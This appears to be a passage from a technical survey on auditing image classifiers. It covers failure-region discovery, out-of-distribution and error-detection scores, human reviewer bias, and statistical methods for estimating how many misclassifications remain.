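Suppose an auditor divides 5,000 images into 50 clusters of 100, and the true error rate is 4% in every cluster. The average cluster has four errors, but some have more by chance. The probability that a given cluster has nine or more is only 1.9%. The probability that at least one of the 50 does is

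1 − (1 − 0.019)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.62

The worst cluster has about nine errors on average, so its error rate appears to be 9%, more than twice the true rate. The auditor can probably also describe the cluster, because the clustering put similar images together. The auditor then has a name and a high measured error rate for a failure region that doesn't exist.

Reviewers can test a suspected failure region by writing down its description and then measuring the error rate on new images that fit it. A sample of 200 such images will contain about 8 errors if the true error rate is 4%, and about 18 if it is 9%. The number of images needed depends on how large a difference matters. Reviewers also have to check the labels of the misclassified images, because a group of wrong labels can look like a failure region.

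Methods that use errors to form clusters exaggerate the error rate even more. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of "zebras with people". If a method returns only the misclassified 10%, the auditor sees a coherent group with an accuracy of zero.

A clustering rule that uses labels and predictions can pick out errors again when it is run on fresh images. The auditor therefore has to select the fresh images by the description alone, without looking at the predictions. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) similarly treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, and argues for testing them by collecting all the examples that fit a description.

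*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the descriptions. Language models propose possible failures of an object detector, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits. The researchers keep a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. To test this, they order the objects by fit, slide a window along them, and use the steepest slope of errors against fit. Choosing the steepest of many slopes can make chance variation look like a pattern, so a description that passes still needs to be tested on fresh data.

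Selecting images by description can be inaccurate, especially when a network does it. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 30% on indoor foxes and 5% on all others. A network tags some fox images as "indoors", but only 60% of them really are. The measured error rate of the tagged images is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, so the region looks less serious than it is.

Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a correction. Let e₁ and e₀ be the error rates of the tagged and untagged images, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of each group that have the right tag. The true error rate of the region is

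(e₁p₀ − e₀(1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

If 95% of the untagged foxes really are outdoors, the error rate of the untagged group is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. The formula then gives the correct value, (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.0625 × 0.4) / 0.55 = 0.30. To estimate p₁ and p₀, a person has to check a sample of the tags. The formula also assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the tagging mistakes, but the researchers found that this isn't always true. For instance, a dark photograph may be hard for both networks.

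### Do people describe the right region?

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at these clusters reach correct conclusions. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five of its classes: airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli. For each class, they took four clusters from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of misclassified images, which made 60 groups.

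The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each group. They were shown each group's 20 most typical images and whether the network had recognised the object in each. They wrote a description of where the network does badly, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the description was to write.

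This produced 180 hypotheses. To test them, the researchers used CLIP to search for images that matched each description and checked the results by hand. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same class.

| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Average number of images that fitted, out of 20 |
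|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot clusters | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino clusters | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even that result rests on 20 groups of images per method, and three people described each group, so the hypotheses weren't fully independent. As the 35% for random errors shows, people can sometimes guess a real weakness without any clustering, perhaps because some difficulties, such as partly hidden objects, are easy to suspect.

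Participants found the clusters easier to describe than the random errors, but a description that fitted well was no more likely to be correct. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters, the number of images that fitted a description had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the methods look for errors, so a cluster can be a misleading sample of the group it seems to represent.

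People also described the same cluster differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for 25% of the 40 clusters, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. An auditor could therefore ask several people to describe a cluster independently and test each description.

Using CLIP to find test images affected the measured accuracy. The network recognised 88% of the 100 broccoli images that CLIP ranked highest, but only 58% of all broccoli images. CLIP may rank clear, typical views higher, and these are also easier for the network. Johnson and colleagues therefore also used CLIP to choose the comparison sample. When they used the full class as the comparison instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but the order of the three methods stayed the same.

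The test images seem to have come from the same collection that the methods had searched, so participants may have already seen some of them. The test was therefore less strict than one with only new images.

No later controlled study appears to have tested whether people's descriptions of failure regions are correct. The closest is an expert study of *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for examining object detectors. Users type a description of a suspected failure, and the tool finds matching images and calculates the detector's performance on them. This makes it easier to test a hypothesis immediately, but the study evaluated the tool, not the accuracy of a large set of hypotheses.

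### Linking a new image to a known confusion

An auditor can also use past errors to explain why a new image looks suspicious. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, sort labelled validation images by their true class a and predicted class b. For a new image with feature vector v, they calculate its average similarity to each group:

P(a→b) = (1/n) Σᵢ κ(v, vᵢ)

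The sum runs over the n images in the group, and κ is a function that is larger for closer feature vectors. The values for all pairs of classes form the confusion density matrix. If the classifier predicts class ĉ for the new image, two sums help to explain the uncertainty:

misclassification score = Σ P(c→ĉ), over all classes c other than ĉ

boundary score = Σ P(c→c), over all classes c other than ĉ

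Suppose the classifier predicts "cat" for a new photograph. The photograph's density is 0.40 among foxes misclassified as cats and 0.01 among dogs misclassified as cats, which add up to a misclassification score of 0.41. Its density is 0.05 among correctly classified foxes and 0.02 among correctly classified dogs, which add up to a boundary score of 0.07. The photograph is therefore more like the known cases of foxes misclassified as cats than like a borderline case. A new photograph like image E could be flagged this way even with a large margin.

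The scores are not probabilities of error, because each group's average ignores how many images the group contains. Suppose the validation set has 5 foxes misclassified as cats and 500 correctly classified cats, and the photograph's density among the correct cats is 0.30. Multiplying each density by the size of its group gives 5 × 0.40 = 2 for the foxes and 500 × 0.30 = 150 for the cats. Ignoring the dogs, the chance that the photograph shows a fox is about 2/152, or 1.3%. If the validation set contained no indoor foxes, the matrix would have no such confusion to match, and the photograph could be mistaken for an ordinary cat.

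## Which errors do all the scores miss?

If image E, the fox in a living room, arrives without a recorded label, no score flags it. Its wide margin, normal outlier score and ten cat neighbours may look like three reasons to trust the prediction, but they all come from the same feature vector. If v(x) is the feature vector of image x, each score has the form

score(x) = g(v(x))

where only the function g differs. If a cat and a fox have the same feature vector, no score of this kind can tell them apart.

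This can happen because training rewards a network only for separating its own classes. If nearly all the cats in the training set are indoors and nearly all the foxes outdoors, the network can separate them by the furniture, and training does little to develop features for snouts or tails. A fox on a sofa may then get almost the same feature vector as a cat on a sofa.

Sometimes the information is in the feature vector but has little effect on the prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examines this with Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. When the training set contained no exceptions, accuracy in the worst group of test images was 38.4%. Yet when the background was removed from the test images, networks trained on the full images classified the birds about as well as networks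 trained only on images without backgrounds. The networks trained on full images had learned useful features of the birds, but their predictions relied too heavily on the background.

An outlier score may detect a difference that the margin misses. Shin and Kim point out that in a network with 768 features, small changes in 767 directions leave the top probability almost unchanged. Their CANARY score uses some of these directions, but they acknowledge that it still can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in those directions too.

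### Uncertain, far away or from outside

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more broadly to using a classifier to detect images from outside the training data. A small margin means that the classifier is uncertain which of its classes to choose, and a large distance means that the feature vector is unusual, but neither is the same as the image coming from outside the training data.

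A network trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 correctly classified 95% of test images from these classes. Its feature vectors for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because training had not required it to separate the two. The Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

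These are small, deliberately difficult cases, so they also ran an "oracle" test on networks trained on ImageNet:

1. Collect feature vectors from ImageNet images and from a set of outside images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Measure its AUROC on new images from both groups.

Unlike an ordinary outlier score, the oracle is trained on examples of the outside images, which an auditor doesn't have. Li, Lu and colleagues treat the oracle's AUROC as the best any score could achieve with those features, and call 1 − AUROC irreducible error. On outside images from classes related to ImageNet's, this error was still above 5% for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge image collection. "Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can miss differences that a curved boundary would capture. Another method could in principle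 beat it.

Limiting the Mahalanobis score to the directions that best separated one set of outside images raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made the score worse on others, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of outside image to expect can't choose the right directions.

Uncertainty scores flag some valid images and miss some outside ones. ImageNet photographs with several valid labels belong in the dataset, but classifiers are often uncertain about them. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from outside images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also often made confident predictions on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes. Across 14 networks and three outside datasets, a top-probability threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of outside images.

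Even a perfect model of the training data wouldn't solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which ordinary images have a single feature x with mean 0, outside images have one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Ranking images by how improbable they are among ordinary images means ranking them by |x|, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by x itself does better, at 0.921, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that outside images tend to have higher values.

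More training data can even weaken one of the signals, disagreement between plausible versions of a model, because those versions become more alike as the data grow. For example, if a classifier of cars and trucks is trained on more trucks, its versions may disagree less about a picture of a dog, although the dog is still unlike anything in the training data.

### What the objection leaves standing

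Reviewers mainly want to find wrong predictions, and images from outside the training distribution are only one source of them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues, as Jaeger and colleagues do, that a score should be judged by the errors it catches. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats this argument for systems that help aircraft land.

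Guérin and colleagues considered a hypothetical perfect detector that rejects every outside image and accepts every ordinary one. They calculated how many classifier errors it would catch with two kinds of network and 27 outside datasets. In most cases where the outside images came from unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors because it accepted every misclassified ordinary image.

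The percentage of errors that a perfect outlier detector catches depends on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier gets 700 of 10,000 ordinary images wrong. If 10,000 images from unknown classes are added, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If only 100 are added, it catches 100 of 800, or 12.5%. In a collection with few images from unknown classes, even perfect outlier detection would leave most errors unflagged.

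It is also unclear when an altered image counts as an outside image. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Rejecting every brightened image would have discarded many correct predictions.

For finding errors, the scores clearly beat chance, as the top probability's average AUROC of 0.854 on Shin and Kim's transformer shows. But an average like this can hide a group of errors that the score ranks badly. AUROC is the average, over all errors, of the share of correct predictions that rank as less suspicious. If 90% of errors have an average share of 0.92 and the other 10% have one of 0.20, the AUROC is

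0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.848

The second group could consist of indoor foxes, whose predictions look more trustworthy than most correct ones.

### Misleading backgrounds and other cues

Researchers can test how a score responds to a misleading cue, such as water behind a water bird, by showing the classifier the cue without the object. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) reports this test on the Waterbirds dataset. When the background matched the bird in 70% of training images, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 74% of backgrounds without a bird, compared with 37% of unrelated pictures.

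*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 existing scores and its own method, SPROD, on five such datasets, using ResNet-50 feature vectors and repeating each test five times. The table shows the average AUROC for separating ordinary images from outside images with a familiar cue.

| Known classes | Outside images | Top probability | Mahalanobis | Neighbour distance | SPROD |
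|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | Backgrounds without birds | 0.623 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| Hair colours | Bald men | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| City cars and country cars | Typical surroundings without cars | 0.385 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| 24 kinds of animal | Other animals on similar backgrounds | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Cues alone, such as a bird feeder | 0.831 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |

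For cars, the top probability did worse than guessing, so surroundings without a car tended to get more confident predictions than real cars. Distances worked much better than the top probability on birds and cars, but not on the 100 ImageNet classes.

The softmax can assign a high probability to an image that is far from every class. If a classifier with two classes uses the negative distance to each class mean as its logit, a photo of a cat at distances of 1.0 and 1.5 gets a top probability of 0.62. A photo of an empty room at distances of 3 and 8 gets 0.99, although it is further from both means. The softmax uses only the difference between the distances, while an outlier score uses the smallest distance.

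SPROD also uses distances to means, but it can give each class several. It first classifies the training images by the nearest class mean. Within each class, it then calculates separate means for the correctly classified images and for each kind of misclassified image. It reassigns the images to the nearest of these means and recalculates the means. Training images of foxes indoors could get their own mean, and a new photograph like E might lie closest to it. If the training set contains no such foxes, SPROD cannot form that mean.

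These tests use images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, whereas E shows a fox, which is one of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines errors within the known classes and finds that accepting only confident predictions raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy in the worst group. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube.

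The invented figures below show how the average result and the worst group's result can move in opposite directions when a system accepts only predictions with a top probability above 0.9.

| Group | All predictions | Accuracy | Accepted predictions | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor foxes | 100 | 40% | 60, of which 10 are right | 17% |
| All other images | 900 | 90% | 700, of which 690 are right | 99% |
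| Total | 1,000 | 85% | 760, of which 700 are right | 92% |

The threshold removes most errors on the other images. On images of foxes indoors, it removes mainly correct predictions, because the classifier is less confident when the animal doesn't match the background.

An ensemble may not reveal such errors either. When networks confidently make the same mistake, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes it to misleading cues or wrong labels. But cues can also increase disagreement. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), three networks trained on digits with an artificial cue often made conflicting, confident predictions on images unlike the training data. Disagreement therefore depends on both the cues the networks have learned and how unfamiliar the image is.

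### Searching for unknown unknowns with people's help

Researchers call a confident wrong prediction an unknown unknown, because nothing warns the user about it. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes a classifier trained on light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs. The classifier confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats, so checking its least confident predictions would probably miss these errors.

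Early work by Attenberg and colleagues asked people to find images or texts that a classifier would get confidently wrong. Later methods search a collection for items that people should label. According to *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020), the first gave every confident error the same value and subtracted the cost of labelling. Another rewarded errors spread across the collection, so the search didn't keep returning to the same group. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a third approach, in which an algorithm generates simple rules that approximate the confident predictions and people look for counterexamples. For the fur example, a rule might be "light fur means cat", and a white dog would contradict it.

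*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) points out that some confident errors are to be expected. If 50 predictions each have a top probability of 0.96 and the probabilities are right, about two will be wrong. Only a count well above two, such as 15, is evidence of a special weakness. A search should therefore compare the number of errors with the expected number, which is the sum of 1 − p₁ over the checked images, rather than just count errors above a confidence threshold.

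In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) at Delft University of Technology asked people to find atypical images without targeting a particular classifier. They used an algorithm to choose a varied subset of 117,000 photographs from 23 classes, then ranked the subset by how unusual the images' network activations were. Six of the researchers annotated 6,000 of the 10,000 highest-ranked images, and crowd workers annotated the rest. The annotators judged 1,925 to be atypical.

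The annotation tool showed each photograph beside visually similar images, random images from its class and a representative selection from that class. People rated the photograph from highly typical to highly atypical and chose reasons from a list. In a sample of 220 atypical images, 60% showed the object in an unusual context, and 29% showed a context more like that of another class.

The researchers tested the selection method and the display separately. Of the first 1,000 images chosen by the full method, 29.1% were atypical, compared with 25.1% using only the varied subset and 22.0% using only the ranking. They did not include a random sample, so the improvement over chance is unknown. To test the display, they assigned 50 workers to each of four versions, and each worker judged six images. Showing all three kinds of comparison image gave the highest average precision, but the differences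 in precision and recall among the versions were not statistically significant.

Classifiers made more errors on the atypical images. The table gives the accuracy of three networks that the researchers trained further on 13 of the classes.

| Network | Typical images | Atypical images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 63.9% | 42.8% |
| VGG19 | 55.7% | 23.0% |
| InceptionV3 | 57.7% | 39.0% |

One network classified a surfer as a canoe, apparently because of the water. It also appeared to use the water to recognise canoes correctly, so even correct predictions can depend on a misleading cue. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues compared accuracy on typical and atypical images but did not report how many of the errors were confident, so their study supports using human judgements of atypicality to find errors in general, not specifically unknown unknowns.

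The selection could also exclude images like E before anyone sees them. To make the subset varied, the algorithm removes images that simple classifiers consistently get right. If there are no recorded labels, it instead removes images on which the classifiers agree, including E if they all classify E as a cat.

### Feature vectors from another network

A separately trained network can help if it represents something that the audited classifier doesn't. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained their networks further on Waterbirds, the networks generally got worse at detecting backgrounds without birds, especially with scores based on features. An auditor may therefore do better with general-purpose features than with features adapted to a biased dataset. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise finds that CLIP and DINOv2 detect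 outside images much better than networks trained only on ImageNet, but that they fail in some cases.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 predictions are confident errors, and the neighbours from a second network contradict 40 of these errors and 5% of the other 9,950 predictions. The reviewer then has about 538 flagged images, of which 7.4% are confident errors, compared with 0.5% of all predictions. Most flags are still false alarms, and the check misses ten confident errors. Those ten may include images in which the same sofa misleads both networks, since cats on sofas are common in other photo collections too.

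Asking about parts of the animal may reduce this risk. In Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, a language model lists K visual attributes for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. CLIP then ranks the attributes of all classes by how well they match the image. In the simplest version, the confidence is the share of the top K attributes that belong to the predicted class. If seven of the top ten attributes belong to cats and three to foxes, the confidence in "cat" is 0.7.

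The gains were small. On ImageNet, a version that gives higher-ranked attributes more weight detected errors with an AUROC of 0.806, against 0.801 for the top probability calculated from the same kind of attributes. The method also checks CLIP's own predictions, so this doesn't test how well an independent network detects errors. *DECIDER* (2024) comes closer to testing that by using CLIP to detect the errors of a separate classifier.

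### Collecting the suspected cases

If reviewers suspect that a classifier relies on furniture, they can separate the furniture from the animal by collecting pictures of foxes indoors, cats outdoors and rooms without animals. A high error rate on indoor foxes alone could mean that foxes are hard to recognise. If the classifier also predicts "cat" for empty rooms and misses cats outdoors, the background is a more likely explanation.

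Such a collection can reveal a weakness but not how often it causes errors in use. If the classifier misclassifies 40% of photographs of indoor foxes, and such photographs make up 2% of those coming in, these errors affect 0.8% of all predictions. The reviewer needs an ordinary sample of incoming photographs to estimate the 2%.

Reviewers can also use collected errors to find more of the same kind. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) used labelled validation images to train a separate model for each class to recognise likely errors. One classifier it tested judged whether people were old or young. Women made up 39.5% of the older people but 55.0% of the older people it misclassified. Ranking the images with these models put more people from such minority groups at the top than ranking them by the classifier's confidence. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026)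 applies a similar idea to object detectors by training a monitor on examples of objects they missed.

This works only for errors similar to the examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It assigned bottles and cans to "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Likewise, a reviewer who collects images of foxes on sofas may learn little about the classifier's errors on foxes in snow.

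### Random checks

Random checks can be done without the auditor suspecting any particular cause of error. Every image has the same chance of being selected, whatever its scores, so E is as likely to be checked as the ordinary cat in A. Random checks can also show how common errors are among the predictions that no score flags.

A random check can miss such errors because they can be rare. Gogulapati's 5,000 most trusted predictions included eight errors, so a random check of 200 would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one. But if a reviewer does find an error, such as a fox on a sofa, they can use the picture to help decide what to collect next.

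## How should reviewers divide their checks, and what can they conclude?

Reviewers need to check both flagged images and randomly chosen ones. Random checks leave less time for flagged images, where errors are more common, but they are needed because the scores can miss many errors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods on the pedestrian labels of a driving dataset, and even the best ones missed up to 66% of the label errors.

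### The review in order

1. Compute the scores on images that the classifier did not train on, because a network may have memorised the labels of its training images.
2. Sort the flagged images by type, since each type needs a different question. If a confident prediction conflicts with the recorded label, the question is which class the image shows. For a high outlier score, it is whether the image belongs in the dataset. For a small margin, it is whether a person can tell the two classes apart.
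3. Judge each image without seeing the model's prediction or the recorded label, and compare the verdict with both afterwards.
4. Check a random sample of unflagged images, shuffled in among the flagged ones.
5. Describe any suspected failure region in words and measure its error rate on new images, because a description that fits a cluster well can still be wrong.

The shuffling in step 4 keeps reviewers from knowing which images were flagged. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold when a reading list contains an unusually high share of cancers. A reviewer who sees only flagged images could similarly expect an error in each one.

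### Why reviewers shouldn't see the model's answer

People are more likely to choose a class if someone suggests it. In *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) compared how often annotators chose a class with and without a suggestion.

| Dataset | Chose the class without a suggestion | Chose it when suggested |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Turkey | 73.3% | 78.0% |
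| MiceBone | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% |

They describe the effect with a simple formula. If a share P of annotators would choose the class unprompted, the share that accepts it as a suggestion is about

A = δ + (0.99 − δ)P

where δ measures the pull of the suggestion. It was 0.10 for CIFAR-10, 0.36 for MiceBone and 0.58 for Plankton. Suppose 20% of reviewers would mistake a certain fox for a cat. With a δ of 0.36, about 49% would call it a cat if the interface suggested "cat". The wrong prediction would then pass review about half the time. Solving the formula for P can partly undo the bias. A correction based on this idea removed between 20% and 65% of the shift on the four datasets.

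Experience may protect reviewers from being misled by AI, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of their ratings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of their ratings either way. Each group gave only 30 such ratings.

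*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect on experts. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers were right on 82.3% of images when the suggestion was correct and on 45.5% when it was wrong.

Reviewers can more easily resist a model's suggested label when it is obviously wrong. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students corrected many wrong suggestions, including some on posts that were easy for people but contained words that led the model to the wrong label. The images in an audit may be less clear than those posts.

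Reviewers can still use the prediction after they have recorded their own verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays first and then saw the AI's answer. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. An auditor can keep the reviewer's initial and final verdicts, using the initial one to estimate the error rate and the final one to catch details the reviewer first overlooked.

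The effort of rejecting an answer also affects how many errors reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emission figures against tables in company reports and told them the figures came from an AI. Participants who had to enter the right value after rejecting a figure missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them. The effect of the extra work is still a reason to make "wrong" as quick to select as "right" and ask for the correct class later.

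The participants caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Image reviewers likewise need written definitions of the classes.

### How to ask the question

Asking reviewers a yes-or-no question about one class can lead them to accept it. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, annotators considered possible classes one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted some other class at least as often as the ImageNet label. They selected far fewer classes when they had to choose among several at once.

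With three classes, a reviewer can choose from cat, dog, fox, "none of these" and "can't tell", but with 1,000 classes the reviewer needs a shortlist. Beyer and colleagues showed up to eight candidates at a time and allowed "maybe" as an answer. An auditor can make the shortlist from the recorded label, the predicted class and a few similar classes, listed in random order without showing where each came from.

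Splitting a question can also help. Penquitt and colleagues first asked 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian. They then replaced this with two questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and asked 11 people each one. The 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would say yes narrowed from 41 to 29 percentage points on average, while working time per box rose from 38 to 57 seconds. When people disagreed, the researchers collected 11 more answers to each question. They warn that low-quality review can add more errors than it fixes.

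A second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers, like annotators, can cling to an initial judgement, especially since reviewing is almost as tedious as annotating.

### What review interfaces offer

Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2020), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, built an interface for reviewing conflicts between labels and predictions. It lists every pair of recorded and predicted classes, with the most frequent conflicts first. Within a pair such as "labelled cat, predicted frog", a map places similar images close together, so a frog mislabelled as a cat may appear apart from the real cats. Reviewers can change a label, confirm it or remove the image.

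In a test, ten people had 15 minutes to clean a set of handwritten digits in which the researchers had planted 3,330 wrong labels. The participants changed about 2,900 labels, 28 of them incorrectly, and on average 477 wrong labels remained. But five systematic swaps, such as 1,400 nines labelled "six", accounted for all but five of the planted errors, and such swaps are easy to correct in bulk. The study had no comparison group using a simpler interface. The tool shows the classifier's probabilities for a selected image, so reviewers do not judge it blind. It also presents only conflicts as possible label errors.

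ScrutinAI lets an analyst filter images by their metadata and switch between sets of labels. *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance* (Görge, Haedecke and Mock, 2023) demonstrates the tool on 490 head scans with four sets of radiologists' labels. A classifier for bleeding in the skull was 92.4% accurate against one set of labels and 88% against another. It detected bleeding in 155 of the 161 scans labelled as bleeding in all four sets, but in only 3 of the 25 labelled that way in just one. Some apparent model errors may therefore be disagreements among radiologists. The researchers did this analysis themselves and did not test the tool with other users.

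*ScatterUQ* (Li, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool with sliders that set limits on the outlier score and the class probability. If an image fails either limit, the tool replaces its predicted class with "OTHER". It then plots the image beside training examples from the nearest class, or from the two nearest if the classifier is unsure. The researchers measured how well the plots preserve distances between feature vectors, but left user tests to future work. None of these evaluations shows that an interface helps people find more errors than a plain ranked list does.

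### Four hundred checks

Suppose a classifier has made 10,000 predictions and the scores flag 1,000 of them. Reviewers check 200 flagged predictions and find 60 errors. They also check 200 of the 9,000 unflagged predictions and find 2 errors. To estimate the total, they scale each error rate up to the size of its group:

1,000 × 60/200 + 9,000 × 2/200 = 300 + 90 = 390

The estimated error rate is 3.9%. Pooling the checks would give 62 errors in 400, or 15.5%. That is about four times too high, because half of the checks went to a tenth of the predictions.

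Both samples have to be random. If reviewers check the 200 most suspicious of the 1,000 flagged predictions, the 30% error rate probably doesn't apply to the other 800. They can still check the most suspicious predictions first to find errors quickly, but they need separate random checks to estimate the error rate.

Each unflagged check represents 45 predictions, and each flagged check represents 5. One mistaken verdict on an unflagged image therefore changes the estimate by 45 errors. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct predictions, they will report about two errors in 200 unflagged checks even when there are none. A second person should recheck every error reported in the unflagged sample.

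### How many errors could remain?

Two errors in 200 checks is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate p at which finding so few errors would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of finding no errors, one error and two errors. The solution is about 3.1%, so the unflagged predictions could contain about 280 errors instead of 90. For the flagged predictions, the same method gives an upper bound of about 36%, or 360 errors instead of 300. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about the unflagged predictions. The two bounds add up to about 640 errors. This limit holds with at least 90% confidence because each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low.

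Even if reviewers had found no errors in the 200 unflagged images they checked, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%, or about 130 errors. They would need to check about 600 unflagged images without finding an error to bring the bound below 0.5%.

The best split between the groups depends on whether reviewers want to find errors or count them. The table assumes true error rates of 30% and 1%. The standard error measures how much the estimated total would typically vary between samples.

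| 400 checks | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 120 | no estimate for unflagged predictions |
| 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | 62 | 71 |
| 135 flagged, 265 unflagged | 43 | 68 |
| At random from all 10,000 | 16 | 97 |

The third row uses Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of checks. Each group's share of the checks is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. Here the even split is almost as precise and finds 19 more errors. Auditors don't know the error rates in advance, but a small first round of checks can provide rough estimates. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts the idea to language and multimodal models.

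### Active testing

Active testing gives every image its own chance of selection instead of dividing the images into two groups. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, draw images one at a time, preferring those the classifier has probably got wrong. To correct for this preference, they multiply the loss of the m-th image by a weight. If the aim is to estimate the error rate, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With N images and M checks, the weight is

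vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

where qₘ is the probability that this draw would select this image. The estimated error rate is the average of the weighted losses. If all remaining images are equally likely, every weight is 1. When M is much smaller than N, the weight is roughly the average chance of selection divided by the image's own chance.

The 400 checks above work in much the same way. A flagged prediction had 5 times the average chance of selection and an unflagged one had 0.56 times, so their weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The weighted average is (60 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.8)/400, or 3.9% again.

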